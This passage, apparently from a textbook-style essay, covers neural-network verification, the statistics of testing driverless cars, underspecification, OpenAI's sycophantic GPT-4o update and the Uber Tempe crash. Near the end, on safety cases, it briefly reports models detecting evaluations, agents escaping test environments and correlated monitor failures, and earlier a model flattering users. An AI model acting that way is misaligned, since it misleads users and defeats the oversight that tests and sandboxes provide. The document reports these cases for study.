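- If x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and f(x) = −x, which also lies between 0 and 1.

Together, the two cases give the exact range, 0 to 1, and prove the specification. Within each case, the network is a straight-line formula, which computers handle easily. If the specification had been "at most 0.9", the same split would have produced a *counterexample*, an input that violates the specification, such as x = 1.

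Modern verifiers combine the two methods by calculating bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, also uses tighter bounds than those above. It encloses each unit between straight lines, which preserves some of the information about shared inputs.

### How the cases multiply

Each ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Ten units give up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

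Many of these combinations cannot occur. In the small network above, for example, no input makes both units active. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a tighter limit. If a network has d inputs, and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units each, the number of regions in which it is a straight-line formula grows no faster than

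n^((ℓ−1)d)

With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each, that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far below 10⁹⁰ but still too many to list.

Katz and colleagues worked with networks of about that size, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Their verifier, Reluplex, delays splitting units for as long as it can, and it often needed to split only about a tenth of them.

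One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay within a fixed limit when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Difficulty also depended heavily on the size of the region. For one test input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1.

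### NP-completeness

A better algorithm might avoid the explosion, but Katz and colleagues gave a strong reason to doubt it. They considered the problem of deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies every constraint in a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. An engineer looking for violations would list constraints such as "x is between −1 and 1, and f(x) is at least 1.1".

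They showed that this problem is *NP-complete*. It is in the class NP because a "yes" can be checked quickly by running the offending input through the network. It is complete because a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every other problem in NP, including many for which researchers have sought one for decades without success. ("Fast" here means that the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size.) They proved completeness by converting any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them.

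*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) corrected a flaw in the original proof of NP-completeness and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with only one layer.

A single input can prove that a network violates its specification, but researchers know of no comparably short proof that works for every network without a violation. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verifying the absence of violations is coNP-complete even for networks four units wide that run repeatedly on their own output. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can reliably even approximate the worst output. These results matter for a network that controls something, because each of its decisions affects its next input.

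### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The NP-completeness of verification does not prove that it must take exponential time. If P equals NP, which is still an open question, a polynomial-time method exists. Even if they differ, the best method might take an intermediate time such as 2^√n.

Froese and colleagues argued that for networks with a fixed number of layers, listing the straight-line regions is essentially the best possible method. They assumed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

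The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, apart from a factor that matters much less, is

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. As n grows, this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion, and both companies had a computer check their proofs.

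The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the claim that verification must take exponential time, though that claim may still be true. Lance Fortnow makes this point about such results generally in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

NP-completeness is unaffected, because its proof never used the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues also have hardness results that rest on a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. This assumption implies, for example, that no algorithm can find k people who all know one another in time f(k) times a fixed power of the group's size. If the assumption holds, no verifier can limit the explosion in running time to the number of inputs while growing only as a fixed power of the network's size. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses the same assumption to recover some of the bounds that the refutation undermined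 for other problems.

The new algorithm does not give engineers a faster verifier either. It helps with another problem only if they can translate that problem into 3-SAT without adding many variables. Suppose a network with n units needed n log n variables. The exponent in the running time would then be roughly C · n · √(log n) · log log n, so for large networks the algorithm would be slower than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes this obstacle for several graph problems. The obstacle is probably bigger for networks, because the translation has to encode binary arithmetic for every weight.

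The gain also can't be achieved in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat *conflict-driven clause learning*, the method practical solvers already use to identify which choices led to a contradiction and avoid repeating them. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, applies the same idea to neural networks.

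### What verifiers attempted in 2025

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, gives the best picture of what the tools are built to handle. In 2025 it ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, with networks of between 100 and 138 million parameters. These are some of them:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice in given kinds of encounter |
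| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after tiny changes to every pixel |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Robustness, direction of change, expected range |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Physical limits hold within a tolerance |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Estimate matches the chosen distance |
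| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to one or more pixels |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generator is large, but it has only five inputs to vary. The vision transformers are tiny because their proposers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Large language models are also transformers. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in AuditBench, has about 900,000 times as many weights as the larger of the two vision transformers.

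The tools may have proved little about some of the networks in the table. A tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 if it ran out of time and −150 for a wrong answer. The next VNN-COMP round was scheduled for July 2026, so the networks may have grown since.

The competition's organisers generally did not know the right answers. When two tools disagreed, the organisers ran the counterexample through the network and accepted it only if it did violate the specification. A mistaken proof is harder to catch because no one notices it unless another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, one of the 25 benchmarks, tests the verifiers themselves.

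A correct proof applies only to the network as the verifier represents it. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and listed stronger guarantees as future work. Chips also round their results, and if a compiler changes how the chip does the arithmetic, the proof may not cover the program that runs in the aircraft.

### Proofs without understanding

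Although large networks are still mostly opaque, engineers can prove some of their properties without understanding how they work. A verifier treats the network as a long formula and needs only the weights and the property to be checked. Reluplex, for example, proved facts about ACAS Xu without anyone knowing what any of the 300 units represented. Secrecy is therefore a more direct obstacle than opacity, since an integrator that cannot get the weights from its supplier cannot run these tools at all.

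The main obstacle to verifying a pedestrian detector is that it lacks a specification, and the second is the size of the network. Making the network interpretable would remove neither obstacle, although engineers who could identify a unit that responds to legs or faces might be able to write more useful partial specifications. Even a full proof would cover only one component, and components that each meet their specifications can still cause an accident together.

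Opacity matters much more once verification fails. Another ACAS Xu property covered cases where the aircraft had plenty of vertical separation from the intruder and the network's previous advice had been "weak left". The network was supposed to repeat that advice or report that the aircraft was clear of conflict. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already suggested that the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce, and this input confirmed it.

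Katz and colleagues wrote that the developers would deal with the failing input by retraining the network. The developers had no fault to repair. Retraining can change every weight, so earlier proofs about the network no longer apply and the engineers have to redo them.

A counterexample can also reveal a fault in the specification. One property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder was distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. The counterexamples showed that the networks and the property were incompatible, but people had to decide which was wrong.

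### Tracing requirements to weights

Safety standards for ordinary software require both evidence that the finished program works and *traceability*, where developers link each requirement to the part of the system that implements it and to the tests that check it. DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, requires these links in both directions, so that an engineer can find the code that implements a requirement or trace a piece of code back to the reason it is there. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, has similar rules for safety requirements.

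The links show which code to revise when a requirement changes. Code with no link to a requirement may do something nobody intended, so developers have to justify or remove it. Uber's one-second delay before braking would have been easy to trace in this way, from the wish to avoid false alarms to a rule in the program.

The small network from earlier can also satisfy such a standard. Suppose one requirement is "return positive inputs unchanged" and another is "return negative inputs with the sign removed". ReLU(x) implements the first and ReLU(−x) the second. But here is another network that gives exactly the same outputs for x between −1 and 1:

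g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2 ReLU(x)

For x = 0.5 the network calculates 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and for x = −0.5 it calculates 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. Both units are now needed to meet the requirement about positive inputs, and one of them is also needed for the requirement about negative inputs. Although this network is fully legible and provably correct, its requirements do not correspond to separate parts.

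Training does not inherently favour a network in which each requirement depends on its own small group of weights. In a network with millions of weights, an honest developer might have to link "detect people pushing bicycles", and every other requirement, to nearly all of them. Her documentation would be complete, but the links would not help her find what to revise or spot behaviour that nobody asked for. Tools that inspect a network's internals might eventually supply more specific links.

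Under recent guidance, developers mainly trace requirements to other evidence, such as the data, training records and test results. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements the existing car standards. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the AI system, set requirements for the data, and support their claims with a structured argument based on analysis and tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning takes a similar approach, called *learning assurance*. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data represents those conditions, and control and document the training. They then verify the trained model, and verify it again in the form that runs on the aircraft, because a compiler can change its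 calculations.

For the pedestrian detector, the chain might run from the requirement "detect people pushing bicycles at night" to a required number of such images, then to the images themselves, the training run and the results on a separate test set. An auditor following it could discover before a crash that nobody had collected the images. But the chain records only what the developers did, so it does not show what the network learned. The experiments on data attribution showed that the presence of suitable examples is weak evidence about which behaviour they produced.

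Formal proofs can provide a small part of the evidence needed for verification. Collins proposed its benchmark partly because aviation authorities want evidence that a network has no unintended functions. A proof of robustness rules out one kind of unintended function, a sudden change in the output near a known input. For most other requirements, developers have to rely on test results and statistical arguments.

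## Validation by testing and operation

Testers can try only a small share of the situations a system will face in use. To conclude that it is ready, they have to generalize from the cases they tried to those they did not. How far they can generalize depends on what they know about how the system works.

### From tested cases to untested ones

Suppose a toll program charges £5 for vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes and £12 for heavier ones. An engineer who has read the code needs only a few tests, such as one light vehicle, one heavy one, one just below the limit and one just above it. If all four charges are right, she can be confident about an untested 7.2-tonne lorry, because the code treats every weight above 3.5 tonnes alike. If she could not see the code, the same results would be much weaker evidence, because it might contain a special rule for lorries of 7 to 8 tonnes.

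An engineer who understands how a program works can sort its inputs into groups that the program handles in the same way, then test one input from each group. Nobody can do this reliably for a perception network. Testers can group photographs by what people see in them, but the network may group them differently. The network that learned to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds had in effect sorted its pictures into sky and bamboo, so even a thousand correct answers about birds in the sky would have been no evidence that it could recognize a bird on the ground.

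Testers who don't understand how a network works can still draw cases at random from its conditions of use and count the failures. Medicine often relies on this kind of evidence. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with little idea of how they worked. But such tests measure only an average failure rate, for the conditions sampled and the version tested. Developers often retrain a network after testing it, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

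### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to show that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would rarely get through them all. With the usual threshold of 5%, that means

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

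Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure (299 by the exact formula). If one trial fails, the tester needs about 470 in total (4.7/p, where p is the failure rate to be ruled out). At this confidence level, the test would wrongly pass a system with a failure rate of 1% one time in 20. This does not mean that a particular system that passes has a 95% probability of a failure rate below 1%.

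Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars for RAND, a US research organisation. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the trade report *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. If each mile counts as a trial, the probability of a death per trial, p, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the cars would have to drive 3/p, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

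Even a good car would probably fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be involved in three deaths on average over that distance, and would have none only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%. Answering more demanding questions takes more driving, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that some would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough to sell.

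### When the network changes

The calculation assumes that p belongs to one fixed system. If engineers change only the code that displays the speed limit, they can read the change and argue that the earlier miles still count as evidence. Retraining a perception network can change every weight, so they cannot make a comparable argument for the new network, which has its own failure rate.

Suppose a company's cars drive 275 million miles without a death, with the miles divided equally among twelve successive versions of its network. The total supports a claim about the average death rate of the twelve versions. The newest version has driven just 23 million miles. That distance can rule out only death rates above about 13 per 100 million miles, twelve times the human rate.

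Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by feeding recordings of old drives to the new network. This is cheap and often catches a version that has become worse at something. But if the new network would have braked earlier than the old one did, the recording does not show how the driver behind would have reacted. The recordings also cover only situations that cars running the old network encountered.

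An engineer might reasonably believe that the new version is probably about as good as the last, particularly if earlier updates rarely made things worse. That belief is based on the developer's record with updates, not on the miles driven.

### What driverless fleets have driven

Companies have now driven many of the miles that seemed out of reach in 2016. The largest body of published data comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo had recorded 127 million driverless miles by September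 2025.

Fifty-seven million miles can be enough to detect a difference in injury crashes because injuries are far more common than deaths. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, a fleet with the same rate would be expected to have 57, and that count would typically vary by about 7 or 8 by chance. A count of ten or fifteen would therefore be very strong evidence that the fleet's rate was lower.

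The data on deaths were still limited. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, 127 million miles would support only the claim that the rate was below 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human average that Kalra and Paddock used. The comparison also depends on the estimated crash rate for human drivers, who often do not report minor crashes. Several of the researchers worked for Waymo, but federal rules require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check part of the count.

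These data are good evidence that the service as a whole, with its maps, remote staff and choice of streets, had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where it ran. They are much weaker evidence about a snowy city, another company's cars or Waymo's next network. A low average crash rate is also compatible with a fault that appears every time a rare situation occurs. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, in some cases after an update meant to prevent it, and Waymo recalled the software.

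The data also do not fully answer Kalra and Paddock's question of what could show a car to be safe before its release, because Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until many such cars were on the road. Releasing them early might save more lives if it helps them improve faster, but a bad crash could turn the public against them. A company can limit the risk by starting with safety drivers and a small area, though it still has to decide when to remove the drivers.

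### Equal scores, different networks

Developers usually judge a new network by its accuracy on *held-out* data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. Two networks can do equally well on this test but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many networks with about the same held-out accuracy. The network it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights.

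One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. No amount of early data on infections can separate these two versions, but they make very different forecasts. In the first, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, the figure is under 5%.

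To look for the same problem in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, varying only the seed and the random starting values. They then ran *stress tests* on all the networks, to measure behaviour that the held-out test does not. Some of these tests used heavily distorted versions of the standard test images, and another, ObjectNet, showed familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

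| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The performance of the copies of ResNet-50 varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A developer could not have avoided the worst copies by choosing the one with the best held-out score, because that score was at most weakly related to performance on the distorted images.

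The effect also appeared in networks meant for real use. Ten versions of a network that detects eye disease were trained identically apart from some random starting weights. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. For two of the versions, calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match how often disease is present) was almost equally good on familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. Among versions of a network that identifies skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance easily explains, though D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

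In language models, the variation concerned stereotypes. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and had them rate how similar pairs of sentences were. All matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the versions differed in how closely their associations between occupations and women followed US employment figures, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

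Current models are far larger than those tested, and heavy pixelation is not a typical condition of use. But BiT, which was trained on much more data than ResNet-50, had the same problem. Changing the seed produces only a few of the networks that a training procedure could produce, so the experiments probably understate the variation.

They also suggest a way to narrow down the cause of a fault. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where the training data rewards the wrong behaviour. In one such case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Any network that scored well on that data would probably have used the marks. If an engineer retrains a faulty network with several random seeds and every copy fails the same way, she should suspect the data or the design. If only some copies fail, the training data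 did not determine how the network should behave in that case, and adding examples of that case may help.

### Knowing the right answer

A stress test is only useful if testers can tell when an output is wrong. What they use to decide this is called a *test oracle*. A precise specification can serve as the oracle, but nobody has one for recognizing pedestrians, so someone has to look at each image. That limits how many cases testers can check, and people may disagree about whether a blurred figure at the edge of the road is a pedestrian.

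One substitute is a metamorphic relation, such as the rule that adding fog should not create new objects. It reveals inconsistency, but a detector that misses the same pedestrian with and without fog still satisfies the rule. Another is to give the same input to several networks and examine the cases where they disagree. This would miss inputs on which the networks all give the same wrong answer. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks tested by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16% of the held-out images and so agreed on 84%, but each network was right on only about 76%. Both therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 8% of the images, which is at least a third of each network's errors.

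Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary software they often measure *code coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. A line that no test has run could contain any mistake, though full coverage does not prove a program correct. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a counterpart for networks called *neuron coverage*, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Their tool altered inputs to make several networks disagree and to activate units that had not yet been active. It found thousands of errors, including steering mistakes in networks for self-driving cars.

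Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues disputed the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). When they generated tests to raise neuron coverage, the tests found fewer defects and looked less natural, and the networks gave a narrower range of answers.

The critics seem to have the better case. DeepXplore recognised errors by comparing networks, which does not require a measure of coverage. The analogy with lines of code is also weak, because a network's behaviour depends on how its units combine. In the network g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2 ReLU(x), the input 0.5 activates both units, so neuron coverage reaches 100% before anyone has tried a negative number. Counting active units may still help testers produce more varied inputs, but a high score is not evidence that they have tested the cases that matter.

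### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI usually develops many small training changes separately, tests each one, and combines them into a single model. This update included changes meant to better use user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that each may have contributed to the sycophancy.

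In a hypothetical example, the main reward subtracts 3 points for a flattering answer, and three new changes each add 1.2. With any one change, the model still loses 1.8 points for flattery, and with any two it loses 0.6. With all three it gains 0.6, so training makes the model more flattering. Testing the changes one at a time or in pairs would reveal no problem. Removing any one of them would prevent the failure, so each counts as a cause under the counterfactual test.

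OpenAI's combined model generally did well in *offline evaluations*, fixed sets of questions given to the model before release, including those on behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in *A/B tests*, where a small group gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well.

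OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The A/B tests were also poorly suited to finding this fault because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had used to train the model. If users rate flattering responses more highly, a test based on those ratings will register sycophancy as an improvement.

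Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had tried the model. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion and committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' judgments, even when the measurements look good. With hindsight this seems right, but OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often did, their unease about this update was weaker evidence than it now appears.

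OpenAI noticed the failure within two days and reverted the update within five. Anthropic took much longer to trace the infrastructure bugs that its evaluations missed later that year. Restoring the old version showed that the update was responsible, but not which of its changes had mattered. A week after the release, OpenAI could still say only that each change may have contributed.

### Right once and right every time

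Many evaluations of language models ask each question once, which can hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The study put each question to 18 models repeatedly and measured how often a model was right on a single try and how often it was consistently right across repetitions and variants.

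The five best models could solve these problems but did not do so every time. They were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and 100% of the time when they had several attempts and needed to succeed only once. When they had to succeed consistently, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. Among weaker models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was as large as 80 percentage points.

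Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it answers the same question correctly four times in a row with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions, it is right all four times on the other 97%. An engineer looking for the fault can replay a question that always fails, but may have to ask a question thirty times to see a random error once.

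The results do not show how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions are therefore harder for AI than randomly chosen easy ones. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more time to reason helped the models much less than it did with text.

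By the rule of 3/p, a company choosing a model would have to test it on about 3,000 representative invoices without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it makes an error less than once in 1,000 invoices. Someone would have to know the right answer for each invoice, and the company would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

### Safety cases

No single test settles whether a system is ready, so developers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power combine their evidence in a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides one into four parts. A driverless taxi service might fill them in like this:

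- *Objectives* are what must hold for the system to be safe enough, for example that its cars cause fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers.
- *Arguments* are the reasons for thinking that the system meets the objectives. The company might argue that the car detects pedestrians, brakes for those it detects, and stops if a sensor fails.
- *Evidence* supports each argument, and might include test results by lighting and type of pedestrian, checks of the braking code, and injury data from driving with a safety operator.
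- *Scope* is where the argument holds, such as certain streets, in dry weather, below 45 mph.

The UK AI Security Institute has described a safety case as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim. The argument is needed because good test results alone do not justify expecting good results outside the tested conditions.

The simplest safety cases for language models have been *inability arguments*, in which test results are used as evidence that a model lacks the skills to cause a certain harm. Before 2025, AISI thought that existing models lacked the capabilities for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and began sketching the arguments that more capable models would require. Once a model is able to cause the harm, its developer has to show that it will not do so or that safeguards would stop it.

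In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, and said that the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release.

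Opacity weakens such a case mainly in the argument that links the evidence to the claim. The taxi company can show that its network detected 99.9% of the pedestrians in a test set. To conclude that the network will detect pedestrians throughout the stated scope, the company needs a reason to think it treats untested pedestrians the same way. A structural engineer could rely on the physics of steel for this step, but the taxi company has only the breadth of its tests. The experiments on underspecification show how much about a network's behaviour such tests can leave undecided.

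A safety case also depends on a list of the ways the system could cause harm. For an ordinary machine, engineers compile the list by working through its parts and asking how each could fail. They cannot do this for dispositions that emerged in training, so they rely on experience and imagination, and the safety case will contain no evidence about behaviours that nobody has thought of. Even a risk they have identified may go untested. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update but had no release test for it.

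Test results are evidence of how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Developers cannot assume that it will, because some models can detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its output did not mention this. Tools that read the values computed inside a model could help to identify such cases, but a safety case that relied on these tools would need evidence that they are accurate.

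Developers can rely less on the model's behaviour by basing part of the argument on the systems around it. OpenAI describes using isolated test environments, safeguards that block certain outputs, and monitoring. Much of this is ordinary software, which engineers can read and sometimes verify, and a limit on network access is meant to work regardless of what the model has learned. Such barriers can also have faults, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents escaped their test environments, but engineers have well-established methods for finding and repairing these faults.

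Failures are also hard to locate in safeguards that are themselves neural networks. If two such monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same action one time in 10,000. If they learned from similar data and miss the same actions, both will miss one in 100. A company that cannot explain why its monitors fail has to estimate how often they fail together by testing them on the same dangerous actions, and it may have few realistic examples.

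## Responsibility among many suppliers

When a system hurts someone, people ask who is responsible, whether or not it had a safety case. After the Tempe crash, accident investigators blamed decisions by several parties, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" covers at least four relations. *Causal contribution* means helping to bring a failure about. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame for it. *Accountability* is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator or a court. As *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes it, the forum questions the actor, judges it and can impose consequences. *Legal liability* means that the law requires someone to pay or accept punishment. In Tempe these fell on different parties:

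| Relation | Question | Answer in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | What helped to bring the crash about? | Uber's software and management, the operator's distraction, the disabled Volvo braking, the woman's decision to cross there |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | Disputed, but the operator and the people at Uber who removed safeguards are the strongest candidates |
| Accountability | Who had to explain their conduct? | Mainly Uber, to the NTSB |
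| Legal liability | Who had to pay or accept punishment? | The operator pleaded guilty to a crime, and Uber settled with the victim's family |

Of the four, only causal contribution applied to Volvo, which had made it possible for Uber to switch off the car's own automatic braking. The NTSB did not list this as a failing or name Volvo as a contributor.

### The decisions behind the Tempe crash

The software's changing labels for the woman mattered because each label affected how it predicted her path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her movements if it had kept labelling her "pedestrian", but it never did.

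At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled the pedestrian "other" and planned to steer around her as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it labelled her "bicycle" and predicted that her path would cross the car's, but there was no longer room to steer around her. The software then began a one-second delay in braking without warning the operator. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

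Uber could easily have predicted that people would cross the road there, even though nobody could have predicted that sequence of labels. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians, including ones crossing away from a crosswalk, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such people on test drives. Uber's software was nevertheless not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

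Uber had also removed several safeguards that might have made up for this. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not choose between competing commands. Both were real engineering problems, but Uber solved them after the crash by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority.

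Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which also allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving.

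The NTSB calls this kind of inattention *automation complacency*. People are poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and get worse as the failures become rarer. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

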